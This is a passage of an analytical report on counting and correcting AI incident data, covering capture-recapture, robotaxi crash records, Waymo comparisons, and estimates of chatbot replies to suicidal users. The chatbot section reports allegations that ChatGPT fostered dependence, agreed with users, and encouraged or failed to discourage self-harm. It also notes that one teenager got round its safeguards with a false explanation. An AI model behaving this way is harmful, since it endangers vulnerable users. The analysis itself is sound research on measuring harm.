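The shares depend only on the ratios between the chances. If every chance in the table were ten times smaller, the true numbers would be ten times larger and the percentages would stay the same. So to work out what share of AI harm is misuse, researchers need to know how much more likely a misuse incident is than a deployment incident to get into the news, but not how much AI harm there is in the world. In this example, deployment accounts for more incidents than misuse once that ratio passes 2.5.

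The result is sensitive to the smallest *p*, which is also likely to be the hardest to measure. If the chance for deployment were 2 per cent instead of 1, deployment's true share would fall to 48 per cent. At half a per cent, it would be 78 per cent. Small counts add to the uncertainty, since at 1 per cent each of the 20 recorded deployment incidents stands for 100 real ones. If a kind of harm has no recorded incidents, dividing by *p* gives an estimate of zero, whatever the value of *p*.

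### Estimating the missing events from two lists

*Capture-recapture* is a way to estimate how many events are missing from every list. Biologists developed it to count animals. They catch some fish, mark them and put them back, then catch another batch and count how many are marked. If a quarter of the second batch is marked, the first batch was probably about a quarter of the fish in the lake.

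Lists of events can take the place of the two batches. With *n₁* events on one list, *n₂* on the other and *m* on both, the total according to Chapman's estimator is:

N = (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1) / (m + 1) − 1

Suppose one list has 100 incidents, another has 80, and 20 are on both. A quarter of the second list is also on the first, which suggests a total of about 400. Chapman's version of this estimate corrects for a bias in small samples and gives 389. The two lists contain 160 distinct incidents, so about 229 would be on neither.

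Feldman and colleagues used the method on police killings. The Counted and the official data shared 487 deaths, and Chapman's formula gives a total of 1,166, which matches their published estimate. By that estimate, only about 44 deaths were on neither list. The Counted included 93 per cent of the total and the official data 45 per cent.

Those percentages are values of *p*. The method is useful for AI mainly because it would supply the numbers the correction formula needs if researchers applied it separately to misuse, design and deployment.

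Health researchers already do this for separate groups. *Estimating Prevalence of Post-war Health Disorders Using Capture-recapture Data* (2022) looked at motor neurone disease (ALS) among US military personnel at the time of the 1991 Gulf War. Recorded cases gave yearly rates of 0.57 per 100,000 for those who had been deployed there and 0.38 for those who had not. Correction raised the rates to 0.76 and 0.44. The ratio between them rose from 1.5 to 1.7 because the records had missed a larger share of the deployed cases. But the size of the correction depends on the model. Six models gave estimates ranging from 40 to 53 deployed cases, and the corrected rate appears to use the highest. Similarly, *Probabilistic Estimation of Hidden Migrant Fatalities Along the Central Mediterranean Route* (2026) divides deadly incidents at sea into strata and estimates the unrecorded ones in each stratum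 separately.

### Would it work on AI incidents?

The obvious lists to try are the AIID, the OECD's AIM and AIAAIC, a repository of incidents and controversies involving AI, algorithms and automation. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) explains that anyone can submit an incident to the AIID or AIAAIC, and that reviewers check it before publication. However, the three databases violate all of the method's main assumptions.

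Capture-recapture requires the lists to be independent, meaning that an event on one list is no more likely than any other event to be on another. But the AIID and AIAAIC both draw mainly on news and trade media, and the AIM takes all its material from a service that collects the world's news. A widely reported incident will therefore tend to appear in all three, which makes the overlap too large and so the estimate too low. In the example above, if shared news coverage added 20 incidents to the overlap, the estimate would fall from 389 to 199.

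The method also assumes that researchers can tell when two entries describe the same event. This is hard with the AIM because it groups articles in a rolling four-day window. A follow-up story a week later can become a separate incident. When Mengesha and colleagues searched the AIM for chatbot conversations connected with self-harm in the United States in 2025, they found 77 matches. After they removed duplicates and articles about general patterns, three individual cases remained. Unmatched duplicates lengthen the lists without adding to the overlap, which makes the estimate too large. If researchers in the example recognised only 10 of the 20 shared incidents, they would estimate a total of 743.

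Both lists must also cover the same kind of event. According to *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), the AIM records incidents and hazards, while AIAAIC records incidents and controversies. In *Does artificial intelligence harm labour?*, Ledford (2025) found 600 American incidents affecting workers in the AIM, of which the monitor had marked 35 per cent as future threats. He found 57 labour incidents in the AIID, where he counted only harms and risks to which AI had already contributed. An event that one database would never accept can't appear in the overlap, which again pushes the estimate up.

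The last and most damaging assumption is that every event has a similar chance of getting onto a list, or at least that its chances of getting onto the two lists are unrelated. The postcode lending model has practically no chance of getting onto any of the three lists. Even a perfect analysis of news-based lists would therefore estimate only the number of AI incidents that might have made the news. Feldman and colleagues avoided the worst of this problem because death certificates and newspaper stories are produced in different ways.

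### The overlap nobody has published

Anyone who still wanted to try would need *m*, the number of shared incidents, which no published study appears to report. Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, used 1,200 entries from the AIID, 1,478 from AIAAIC and 7,027 from the AIM. They warn that the same incident may be in more than one database, and they did not remove such duplicates.

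Jiao and colleagues removed duplicates from their incidents involving children, then credited each incident to a single source. The AIID may therefore hold more child-related incidents than the 47 they credited to it. Removing duplicates is right for counting incidents, but capture-recapture can only be used if researchers report how many they removed.

Allmendinger and colleagues came closest. They pooled entries that shared a web address or an AIID number, grouped others with similar text and dates up to 45 days apart, and used a language model to decide which described the same incident. They told the model to keep uncertain matches separate, preferring to leave a duplicate rather than risk erasing an incident. This rule is sensible for a catalogue but would bias a capture-recapture estimate upwards. Their paper reports the merged totals but not the overlap.

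Subtracting the number of distinct incidents in the AIID and AIAAIC from the sum of the two databases' sizes gives a rough estimate of their overlap. Allmendinger and colleagues found 2,872 distinct incidents across both, and the AIID's numbering had reached 1,618 shortly before. The size of AIAAIC is less clear, because Popchanovska and colleagues used 1,478 entries but also mention more than 2,000 incidents.

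| Assumed size of AIAAIC | Implied overlap with the AIID | Chapman's estimate of all incidents |
|---|---|---|
| 1,478 | 224 | about 10,600 |
| 2,000 | 746 | about 4,300 |

This is too crude to use as an estimate, since the AIID has some unused numbers and the databases' dates do not quite match, but it shows how much the result depends on the overlap. The lower figure can't be right if the three databases count the same things, because adding the AIM brought the number of known incidents to 9,001. Either the AIID and AIAAIC overlap far more than independent lists would, or the AIM holds thousands of duplicates and events that would not qualify for the other two, and probably both are true.

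### What researchers can correct now

Researchers can fix some problems just by working carefully with the existing reports. They can merge duplicates, separate general stories from individual events, and count victims as well as incidents. Editors could also tag entries that came from a deliberate search, so that analysts can leave them out when they look at trends.

Delay is also fairly easy to handle. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) uses AIID data to estimate how long incidents usually take to be reported. It then uses that estimate for nowcasting, which means filling in the counts for recent months, for which many reports have yet to arrive. Its model also uses Google searches as a measure of public attention, to help separate a rise in harm from a rise in interest.

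Attention is harder to correct for than delay, because *p* can move in both directions. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for insuring AI agents, argues that public interest in AI first inflates the AIID's counts, and that journalists may later lose interest in incidents as AI becomes routine. The OECD reports that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news even though they seem to be getting more attention. If *p* for a given kind of harm stayed constant, the trend in the count would be right even though the level was wrong. That assumption may be reasonable when comparing similar incidents in two adjacent years, but it is much less safe over a decade.

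None of this corrects the shares for design, deployment and misuse. That would require a value of *p* for each cause, or at least the ratios between these values, and nobody has measured them. Without them, researchers can only calculate upper and lower limits for each share. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) recommends doing this for incident databases, using a method from the economist Charles Manski that allows unreported cases to differ as much as possible from reported ones. For example, 43 per cent of Allmendinger and colleagues' incidents involved malicious use. If the databases had missed half of all incidents, the true share could be anywhere from 21 to 71 per cent. If they had missed nine in ten, the range would be 4 to 94 per cent.

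Researchers could narrow those limits by doing for AI harms what Connor and Wesolowski did for car crashes. They would take a complete list of one kind of AI harm, compiled by someone other than a journalist, and count how many of the events are in the AIID. Court orders punishing lawyers for invented citations might work, since courts keep their own records. California's compulsory crash reports make the comparison possible for robotaxis.

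## Robotaxis in California: news counts against mandatory reports

California requires companies that test self-driving cars on public roads to report every collision, however slight, within ten days and their cars' mileage every year. Robotaxis, or driverless taxis, are therefore the only kind of AI system with both mandatory incident reports and a measure of exposure. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* uses these records to check whether the AIID reasonably reflects what happens on the road.

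The researchers compared the monthly numbers of 75 AIID incidents filed under autonomous vehicles, from July 2014 to February 2025, with those of collisions that companies had reported to California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) since January 2019. They put the shared period at 85 months, although the dates they give span only 74. The AIID had at most four incidents in a month, while the DMV had up to 22 collisions.

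The two series were only weakly correlated. Their correlation was 0.123, where 1 would mean that they rose and fell together and 0 would mean no relationship. News can lag behind events, so the researchers also shifted one series by up to six months in either direction. The highest correlation was then 0.199, which was not statistically significant.

### Sorting months into phases

During the COVID-19 pandemic, case counts were often too unreliable for exact estimates, so health agencies classified outbreaks by phase. The researchers propose classifying AI incidents the same way, using six phases: no evidenced occurrence, rare occurrence, rapid expansion, endemic and unmitigated, endemic and mitigated, and rare and mitigated. A harm is "endemic" when it has settled at a persistent level and "mitigated" when something is limiting it.

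The method corrects the counts for reporting delay, exposure and media attention before assigning a phase. For cars, the researchers could only partly make these corrections. They had mileage data only from December 2020 to November 2024, so they used raw counts for earlier months. They apparently didn't adjust for media attention, because they judged that bursts of coverage after a fatal crash were too brief to matter.

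They then assigned phases to the AIID and DMV series separately. The phases matched in 15.3 per cent of months, compared with 9.7 per cent expected by chance (a kappa of only 0.062).

This test was harsh because the two series could match in at most 39 of the 85 months. The AIID had no incidents in the other 46, which were therefore labelled "no evidenced occurrence". The DMV series could never receive that label, because companies reported at least one collision every month. The series matched in 13 of the 39 months, compared with about eight expected by chance. That gives a kappa of roughly 0.15, which is poor but slightly better than chance.

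The researchers also used an algorithm to find turning points, where the average level of a series shifts. It found five in the DMV series and three in the AIID's, with two in common, in February 2021 and November 2024. All the dates are a multiple of five months apart, which suggests that the algorithm considered only every fifth month. If so, it had about 14 months to choose from, and three dates picked at random would match at least two of the DMV's five about 27 per cent of the time.

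One change the AIID missed was a large drop in collisions involving robotaxis run by Cruise, a General Motors company. In October 2023 a Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had knocked into its path, and Cruise suspended its service. Its collisions in the DMV records fell from between six and eight a month to almost none, while incidents in the AIID rose slightly in the six months after the suspension. The rise was not statistically significant, but the researchers attribute it to a burst of news coverage, which would mean that the press was paying more attention to robotaxis while fewer of them were crashing.

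### Two lists of different things

The counts disagree partly because their case definitions differ. Besides robotaxi crashes in California, the AIID's 75 incidents include crashes elsewhere, crashes involving Teslas on Autopilot, and a 2017 incident involving the navigation app Waze and a wildfire.

The DMV's list has the opposite problem, because it includes collisions that hurt nobody. Waymo, the leading American robotaxi company, estimates that in 41 per cent of the collisions it reports to the federal government, excluding those with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, no vehicle's speed changed by as much as one mile an hour. A database of harms has no reason to include most of these. The weak correlation is good evidence that the AIID is a poor guide to how often robotaxis hit things. The AIID may be a better guide to how often they injure people, but the researchers did not test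 this.

They also compared monthly totals rather than individual crashes, so their results do not give the chance that a crash gets into the AIID, which is the *p* needed to correct the shares. The results do give a rough ceiling. The DMV records contained 793 collision reports, so even if all 75 AIID incidents had been among them, the AIID would have included fewer than one in ten. The true figure must be lower because some of the 75 incidents involved Teslas or happened outside California. Matching the two lists crash by crash, separately for minor and serious crashes, could provide it.

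### Did experts see what the statistics missed?

According to the abstract of *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, "expert reading of the same data recovers regime boundaries the statistics miss". If so, experts could make up for poor data in fields without official records, such as deepfakes, where the researchers also applied their phases.

The evidence for this is thin. The researchers seem to have read the AIID reports themselves and picked out three events: Waymo's first incident in California in February 2016, Cruise's arrival, which they date by an incident in June 2022, and Cruise's withdrawal after October 2023. The paper does not describe a panel of experts. They say they could identify two of the most important turning points in the official data from these events.

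But the same paper plots and analyses the DMV series, and the researchers do not say that they read the AIID before they saw that series. They deliberately left out companies' safety reports, but they could still have known the answer, because anyone who follows the industry knows when Cruise stopped.

The match is also loose. The readers' turning points of June 2022 and October 2023 are six months and two months later than the nearest DMV turning points, December 2021 and August 2023. February 2016 is before the comparison starts. The readers had another advantage because they excluded Teslas and incidents outside California, while the algorithm used the unfiltered list. Running the algorithm again on the filtered list would show how much of the improvement came from expertise.

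A more basic problem is that the readers assumed robotaxis do not become more dangerous per mile, reasoning that no company would want that. Under this assumption, any change in the number of incidents must come from a change in the amount of driving. The researchers accept that they identified changes in deployment and not in risk. But an expert who makes this assumption can't discover that a software update made the cars more dangerous.

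A fair test would use people who had not seen the official figures, and would preferably cover a place or industry they did not know well. They would write down their dates before anyone opened the records.

### What a denominator adds

The AIID had 39 autonomous-vehicle incidents in the four years for which the researchers had mileage. The cars drove 23.4 million miles in that time, so the rate was 1.67 incidents per million miles. The rate fell by an average of 0.023 a month, while the raw count stayed flat. The researchers suggest that growth in driving, rather than growing danger, accounts for the number of incidents.

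They may be right, but the decline has a p value of 0.274. If the rate had not been changing, random variation would produce a trend at least this steep, in either direction, about 27 per cent of the time. The estimated decline is about 1.1 incidents per million miles over the four years, which would be a big improvement, but the data are also compatible with no change or with a rise of about 0.9.

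The mileage looks incomplete. The highest monthly total in the researchers' data is 1.05 million miles for all companies, in August 2023. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, cites Waymo figures of 18.5 million driverless miles in San Francisco and Los Angeles in 2024, or about 1.5 million a month. The DMV's annual reports probably cover testing and leave out much of Waymo's commercial service. If so, the denominator is too small, especially towards the end of the period, and the real rate may have fallen faster than the researchers estimated. The numerator is also flawed because it includes incidents from outside California.

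*Automated Vehicle Crash Sequences* (2021) examined 168 California crashes from 2014 to 2019 in which the software had been driving, and found that 62 per cent were rear-end collisions. This high share could mean that self-driving cars brake in ways that surprise the driver behind, which would be a design cause, or that they rarely crash in other ways. Better mileage data could help settle which explanation is right, which a crash count alone can't do.

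Teoh and colleagues used mileage data for Waymo's driverless cars from 2021 to 2024 to calculate how often other vehicles rear-ended them. For crashes serious enough for a person to report to the police, the rate was 0.26 per million miles, compared with 0.43 for human drivers in the same areas. The Waymo rate is based on only 13 crashes, so the true rates could be about equal, but there is no sign that other drivers rear-end Waymos unusually often.

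Even a perfect count of miles would not show what caused any particular crash. In some of the 13, the Waymo may have stopped for no good reason, and in others the driver behind may have been looking at a phone.

### What the crash forms say about cause

The official forms contain much more than a typical news story. California's form records who made the car, whether the software was driving, how each vehicle was moving before the crash, and whether the other party was a vehicle, a cyclist or a pedestrian. It also includes the weather, the lighting and a written account. *AVOID* (2023) and *Crash Themes in Automated Vehicles* (2020) both describe what these reports contain, and neither mentions a field for fault.

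NHTSA has also required crash reports nationwide since 2021, mainly to find defects that might justify a recall. Its *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) covers crashes in which the automation was on at any point between 30 seconds before impact and the end of the crash. A company therefore can't avoid a report by having the software hand over control just before impact, but a reported crash may have happened when the software wasn't driving. Teoh and colleagues read the reports for highly automated vehicles and judged that the automation had not been in control in 107 of 977 incidents.

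The 977 incidents produced 1,692 records because companies filed updates and two companies sometimes reported the same crash. Mandatory reports therefore also need the kind of cleaning that the AIID does.

The reporting rules changed on 16 June 2025. Companies now have five days instead of one to report the most serious crashes, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025). Less serious robotaxi crashes usually have to be reported only if the damage exceeds $1,000, though some with less damage still count, such as those involving no other vehicle. A tow-away alone triggers a report for a robotaxi but not for a car with driver assistance such as Autopilot. The new form also left out the postcode of the crash until NHTSA restored it in September 2025, according to Waymo.

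NHTSA planned to propose a permanent version of the order, according to Mondaq's *NHTSA to propose rule codifying crash reporting requirements for automated driving*. In mid-2026, NHTSA still described the 2025 amendment as the basis for its data.

A change like this can look like an improvement in safety. Mengesha and colleagues estimate that American autonomous vehicles had about 9.4 incidents with injury or property damage per million miles in 2024 and 5.4 in 2025. Their model gives a 91 per cent probability that the harm is being mitigated. If their count comes from the federal reports, though, some of the fall may be due to the $1,000 threshold, because a company that had to report a scrape in May 2025 might not have had to report the same scrape in July.

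Companies may ask NHTSA to keep three items confidential: the version of the automation, whether the car was operating in the conditions it was designed for, and the written account. A coder would most want these items. The version could connect a series of crashes to one software release, which would suggest a design cause. Driving outside the intended conditions suggests a deployment cause. The written account is often the only place to learn who did what.

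Teoh and colleagues had to infer each vehicle's role from these accounts, nearly all of which had some words blacked out. They judged that the automated vehicle was or might have been the main contributor in 23 (14 per cent) of the 159 crashes they thought a person would have reported to the police. Design may have helped cause more than 14 per cent of these crashes, because their coding, like NHTSA's critical reason, records only one main contributor per crash.

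### Waymo against human drivers

Waymo publishes its own comparison with human drivers, and by June 2026 it covered 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel. The rates below are crashes per million miles, whoever was at fault:

| Outcome | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference | Adjusted for unreported human crashes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer | Yes |
| An airbag opened in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer | No |
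| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer | No |

The adjustment matters because Waymo has to report every injury crash, while human drivers often do not call the police. NHTSA estimates that 32 per cent of injury crashes are not reported to the police. Waymo raises the human figure to account for this, presumably by dividing it by 0.68, the share reported. This is the same correction as dividing *n* by *p* for AI incidents, except that here NHTSA has provided an estimate of *p*. Without the adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.6 and the difference would be 74 per cent instead of 82. Waymo acknowledges that the national estimate may not fit the cities where it operates.

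Waymo does not adjust the other two outcomes for underreporting, because it knows of no estimate for airbag crashes. People probably fail to report some of these crashes too, so the comparison should be biased slightly against Waymo.

Teoh and colleagues instead accounted for under-reporting by leaving the human figures unchanged and removing robotaxi crashes that were too minor for a reasonable person to have reported. Waymo then had 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68 per cent fewer than the 4.06 for human drivers. Deciding what a reasonable person would report is subjective, but they kept doubtful cases in Waymo's count. The two methods have different weaknesses, and both found a large difference. Teoh and colleagues were also independent of Waymo, although they relied on its mileage figures.

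In some places, the choice of which human drivers to compare against matters more than the adjustment for under-reporting. Waymo puts the human rate of injury crashes in San Francisco at 6.71 per million miles, and Teoh and colleagues put it at 1.27. The adjustment explains only part of the gap. Waymo gives extra weight to the parts of the city where its cars drive most, and dense areas have more crashes. Teoh and colleagues used the whole urban area, including Oakland. Waymo still has fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers in both comparisons, by 90 per cent in its own and about 76 per cent in the other, though the latter rests on only five Waymo crashes.

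Crash rates also depend on whether they count crashes or vehicles. According to Waymo, US police recorded 1.9 crashes per million miles in 2022, but 3.3 crashed vehicles, because most crashes involve more than one vehicle. A robotaxi company counts its own vehicles, so the second figure is the right comparison. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* compares its 1.67 AIID incidents per million miles with a national rate of about 2.1 crashes, which makes human drivers look safer than a per-vehicle rate would.

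These results don't yet cover deaths separately, because Waymo has not driven enough miles for a reliable comparison. Part of the reduction in injuries comes from empty cars, because the Waymo had nobody inside in 31 of the 64 Waymo crashes that Teoh and colleagues counted. Empty cars can't explain the airbag result, since airbags open whether or not anyone is inside.

As with Autopilot, a low crash rate does not rule out design causes, especially when it is compared with a human average that includes drunk and distracted drivers. Waymo declines to publish who was at fault in its crashes because it regards fault as a legal question. It points instead to insurance claims, a rough guide to legal responsibility. In a study of 25 million miles, Waymo had 92 per cent fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers.

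### Estimating exposure from the other driver

Traffic researchers often lack mileage data. They may know how many teenagers crash at night but not how far teenagers drive then. One solution is *quasi-induced exposure*, which uses the drivers who were not at fault in crashes as a sample of who was on the road. A careless driver hits whoever happens to be there, so the drivers he hits should resemble the surrounding traffic.

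Suppose that there are 1,000 two-car crashes at night, and that teenagers are 200 of the drivers at fault but only 80 of the others. Teenagers then make up about 8 per cent of the traffic and cause 20 per cent of the crashes:

relative risk = share of drivers at fault / share of drivers not at fault = 20% / 8% = 2.5

The data from Teoh and colleagues can be used to test this method because the mileage is known. In rear-end crashes between two vehicles, the driver behind is usually at fault. Waymos hit the vehicle in front twice and were hit from behind 13 times. Among human drivers overall, the two numbers are equal because every such crash has one driver who hits and one who is hit. The method therefore puts Waymo's risk of causing a rear-end crash at 2/13 of the human risk, or 85 per cent lower. Using the actual mileage, Teoh and colleagues found it was 91 per cent lower.

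The results are close, but one side has only two crashes, so the match could be luck. The method also underestimated Waymo's mileage. If other drivers hit Waymos as often per mile as they hit anyone else, 13 such crashes would imply about 30 million miles, but Waymo had driven 50 million. Chance could explain the gap, or Waymos may be good at avoiding other drivers' mistakes. Drivers with that skill are rarely the innocent party in a crash, so the method underestimates how much they drive and makes them look more dangerous than they are. The method also depends on fair judgments of fault. If police tend to blame teenagers when fault is unclear, teenagers will seem riskier than they are.

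No other area of AI seems to offer a close equivalent, because the method needs an innocent party selected by chance from the same population of users. When a chatbot harms the person talking to it, there is no second party. Fraud and fake nudes have victims, but the culprit usually chose them, and they need not use AI at all. Software agents that trade or negotiate with one another might eventually come closer, if someone recorded which agent caused each failure.

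A looser version could work in more places by using incidents that the AI system could not have caused to estimate how often people use it. Suppose a hospital suspects that a dosing program leads to overdoses but has no record of how often doctors consult it. It could check how often doctors had used the program for patients involved in unrelated mishaps, such as lost blood samples. If doctors had used it in 30 per cent of those cases and 60 per cent of the overdoses, the odds of an overdose would be 3.5 times as high with the program as without it. Doctors may use the program for their most complicated patients, so the hospital would have to compare similar cases. It would also need records of mishaps in which AI played no part, which the AIID does not collect.

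## Chatbots and self-harm: from counts to causes

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. That August his parents sued OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. The two sides have the same chat logs but draw opposite conclusions about the cause.

His parents blame the design. In their amended complaint, Edelson PC's *Raine v. OpenAI*, they argue that OpenAI built GPT-4o, the model he used, to make people depend on it. It remembered intimate details, imitated human empathy and tended to agree with the user. They also allege that OpenAI twice loosened ChatGPT's instructions on self-harm, which it had originally refused to discuss. In May 2024 OpenAI instructed it to stay in such conversations, and in February 2025 OpenAI removed suicide and self-harm from the list of disallowed content. Their son went from a few dozen chats a day in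 January 2025 to more than 300 a day by April.

OpenAI denied responsibility in November 2025. Its lawyers argued that the cause, if anything could be called one, might be "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use of ChatGPT", as quoted in Gizmodo's *OpenAI Court Filing Cites Adam Raine’s ChatGPT Rule Violations*. They also pointed to risk factors Adam Raine already had, and wrote that ChatGPT had directed him to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times, according to Insurance Journal.

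"Unforeseeable" is the hardest to defend of the five kinds of use in that passage. As with Autopilot, a maker can reasonably be expected to design against misuse it could foresee. OpenAI had instructions for what ChatGPT should do when a user talked about suicide, so it had foreseen that users would.

Both accounts could be accurate. A chatbot can refer someone to a helpline a hundred times and still encourage him to harm himself in some of the thousands of other exchanges. The OECD's monitor lists both causes in the death of another 16-year-old, in England. *Teenager Dies by Suicide After ChatGPT Provides Harmful Advice* (2026) reports that he got round ChatGPT's safeguards with a false explanation, and that the system's failure to withhold harmful information contributed to his death.

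### The lawsuits so far

In February 2026, a San Francisco Superior Court judge agreed to coordinate twelve cases against OpenAI (*ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, 2026). OpenAI had supported this, and the Raines had opposed it. The plaintiffs' claims about ChatGPT range from reinforcing delusions to endorsing suicidal thoughts, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). Some of the plaintiffs are users who survived. MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026) reports that by August the defendants included Microsoft and the court had approved a leadership team for the plaintiffs' lawyers. In October, Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents several families, announced three more suits, one over the death of a 15-year-old.

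Florida also sued OpenAI in June 2026. On 14 October the attorneys general of Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued in their own state's courts. They argue that OpenAI made ChatGPT agreeable to win users' trust, and that the chatbot then reinforced delusions and gave dangerous medical advice, according to Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and that no system can be perfect. No court appears to have decided yet whether ChatGPT caused any of the deaths.

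Someone who coded these lawsuits by cause would find a design cause in nearly all of them, mainly because of how the law works. A plaintiff who sues over a dangerous product usually has to show that it was defective or lacked a proper warning, and blaming the customer is a standard defence. Tech Justice Law's *Carrier v. OpenAI* (2026), a complaint over a different death, lists the same seven claims as the Raines' complaint in the same order.

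### A question precise enough to count

Mengesha and colleagues used chatbots and self-harm to demonstrate a format for questions about AI harm, which they call SORT. An analyst has to specify four things before counting anything:

| Part | Meaning | In this case |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Who or what is at risk | Conversations between US users and chatbots |
| Opportunity | What exposes them to the harm | The user seeks support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm |
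| Risk event | The harm to be counted | The chatbot encourages these thoughts or fails to discourage them |
| Timeframe | The period | A calendar year, here 2024 and then 2025 |

The first two parts define the denominator and the third defines the numerator. The analyst then estimates both from direct measurements or, if there are none, by combining partial sources. If there are no partial sources either, the analyst asks experts, and gives up if their plausible range spans more than a factor of 100.

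Mengesha and colleagues started with the databases. In the AIID, individual cases tripled from two in 2024, both suicides, to six in 2025. Total matching entries rose sixfold, from two to twelve, because the 2025 entries also included three safety tests in which chatbots had given bad replies and three general stories, one of them about OpenAI's own figures on suicidal users. Some of the rise in individual cases may reflect growing media attention, as Atherton told Booth about AI incidents in general.

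For their main estimate, they turned to published figures on use. ChatGPT had about 140 million weekly users in January 2024. About 18 per cent of its users were American, and it had about 75 per cent of web traffic to chatbots, so the number of Americans using any chatbot each week was roughly:

140 million × 0.18 / 0.75 = 34 million

By December 2025 the same method gives 243 million. OpenAI had estimated that 0.15 per cent of people who use ChatGPT in a given week show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Mengesha and colleagues applied this percentage to every chatbot and every week, which gave about 4 million relevant conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025.

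They then estimated how often chatbots replied badly, again from OpenAI's figures: 60 per cent of the time until July 2025, 20 per cent in August and September, and 8 per cent from October. Working through the months with these inputs gives roughly the following:

| Period | Relevant conversations | Share with a bad reply | Conversations with a bad reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of 2024 | 4 million | 60% | 2.4 million |
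| January to July 2025 | 5.5 million | 60% | 3.3 million |
| August and September 2025 | 2.5 million | 20% | 0.5 million |
| October to December 2025 | 4.4 million | 8% | 0.4 million |

The 2025 rows add up to slightly more than the published totals of 12 million conversations and 4 million bad replies because of rounding. Bad replies rose about 1.7-fold while relevant conversations tripled, so the rate of bad replies fell from 60 per cent to about 33 per cent. The paper prints this change as "3/1.7 = 0.55", with the fraction upside down. Mengesha and colleagues call such a pattern "mitigating", meaning that more people are exposed but each exposure is less harmful.

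They give the "mitigating" classification a probability of only 58.6 per cent, with 9.8 per cent for "escalating" and 31.6 per cent for "unclassifiable", which is how they classified deepfake scams and cyberattacks. These figures allow for each harm estimate to be wrong by a factor of two and each exposure estimate by a factor of 1.5. The method they describe seems to give about 82 per cent for "mitigating" and only 4 per cent for "unclassifiable", so their software may include a step they don't describe. With either set of figures, a falling rate is about six times as likely as a rising one.

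Comparing whole years also hides changes within 2025. These inputs give a peak of around 650,000 bad replies in July and around 130,000 in December, about the same as in January 2024, when chatbots had a seventh as many American users. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't detect a rise and fall within one period.

### How good are the inputs?

Nearly everything in this estimate depends on one web page, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). OpenAI warns that its figure of 0.15 per cent is an early estimate that may change materially. Rare events are hard to measure because a detector's false alarms can outnumber its correct findings. If 10 in every 10,000 users are planning suicide, and the detector catches 8 of them but wrongly flags 10 other users, it will flag 18 people, almost twice the true number.

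The 0.15 per cent also does not quite match the SORT question, because OpenAI looked for signs of planning or intent, while the question concerns people seeking support, including support over self-harm without any wish to die. Mengesha and colleagues used the same percentage for both years, so their threefold rise in relevant conversations reflects only the rise in chatbot users. If people also became more willing to confide in chatbots over that period, exposure rose faster than they estimated.

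The shares of bad replies are a bigger problem. OpenAI measured them on conversations chosen to provoke bad replies, and it says the error rates "are not representative of average production traffic". Mengesha and colleagues treated them as representative. The true rate in 2024 was probably well below 60 per cent, so the estimates of 2.4 million and 4 million are probably much too high.

As with news counts, an overestimate would not distort the trend if it stayed constant, but it would stay constant only if the newer models improved as much on ordinary conversations as on hard ones. OpenAI reports that, in real use, inadequate replies about self-harm fell by about 65 per cent as it introduced its latest safeguards, which is consistent with the drop from 20 per cent to 8.

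The earlier step, from 60 per cent to 20, is more doubtful. Clinicians who rated 630 replies for OpenAI found 52 per cent fewer undesired ones from the new GPT-5 than from GPT-4o, whereas a drop from 60 per cent to 8 is a fall of 87 per cent. With the clinicians' figure, the overall rate in 2025 would have been 19 to 29 per cent lower than in 2024, rather than 45 per cent lower, depending on when the improvement came. A change that small is well within the margin of error that Mengesha and colleagues allow.

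OpenAI published no comparable figures for the models that came before GPT-4o, which it launched in May 2024, so Mengesha and colleagues assumed 60 per cent for them as well. The true figure for that earlier period could be quite different if the Raines are right that ChatGPT used to refuse to discuss self-harm. It would also depend on whether a bare refusal counts as failing to discourage someone.

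OpenAI defined a good reply, chose the test conversations and recruited the clinicians, and it has an interest in the result. The whole count depends on the clinicians' judgments, and they agreed with one another on 71 to 77 per cent of replies. If they rated about half of the replies undesirable, they would agree on 50 per cent by chance, and kappa would be between 0.42 and 0.54, which is moderate agreement.

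Finally, OpenAI's figures cover only OpenAI. By the end of 2025 about four in ten chatbot users were using another company's chatbot, and as of May 2026 Google had not released comparable data for Gemini. If the other companies' chatbots had not improved at all, the overall rate for 2025 would have been about 43 per cent instead of 33. Character.AI, which had 45 million monthly users in 2025, is particularly worrying because it is popular with teenagers and its characters tend to validate whatever a user thinks.

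There is fairly good evidence that ChatGPT's replies improved in the second half of 2025, but poor evidence of how many bad replies ChatGPT or other chatbots gave.

### Replies are not injuries

Even with perfect inputs, the estimate would count bad replies rather than injuries. The total would include a user who got a useless answer and then rang a friend, but miss one who got a good answer and died that night. Converting 4 million bad replies into a number of injuries requires knowing how often a bad reply changes what someone does.

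The news reports have the opposite weakness, because they start from a death and work back to the chat logs. Many people who die will have used a chatbot whether or not it affected them. Mengesha and colleagues cite an October 2025 survey in which 35 per cent of American adults aged 18 to 49 used AI tools for mental health support at least weekly. If chatbots had no effect, and people at risk used them only as much as everyone else, about 350 of every 1,000 people in that age group who died by suicide would still have been weekly users. A spring 2025 survey found that 52 per cent of American teenagers regularly used AI companions and that 12 per cent used them for emotional support. These surveys help measure exposure, but they can't show whether using chatbots led to more harm.

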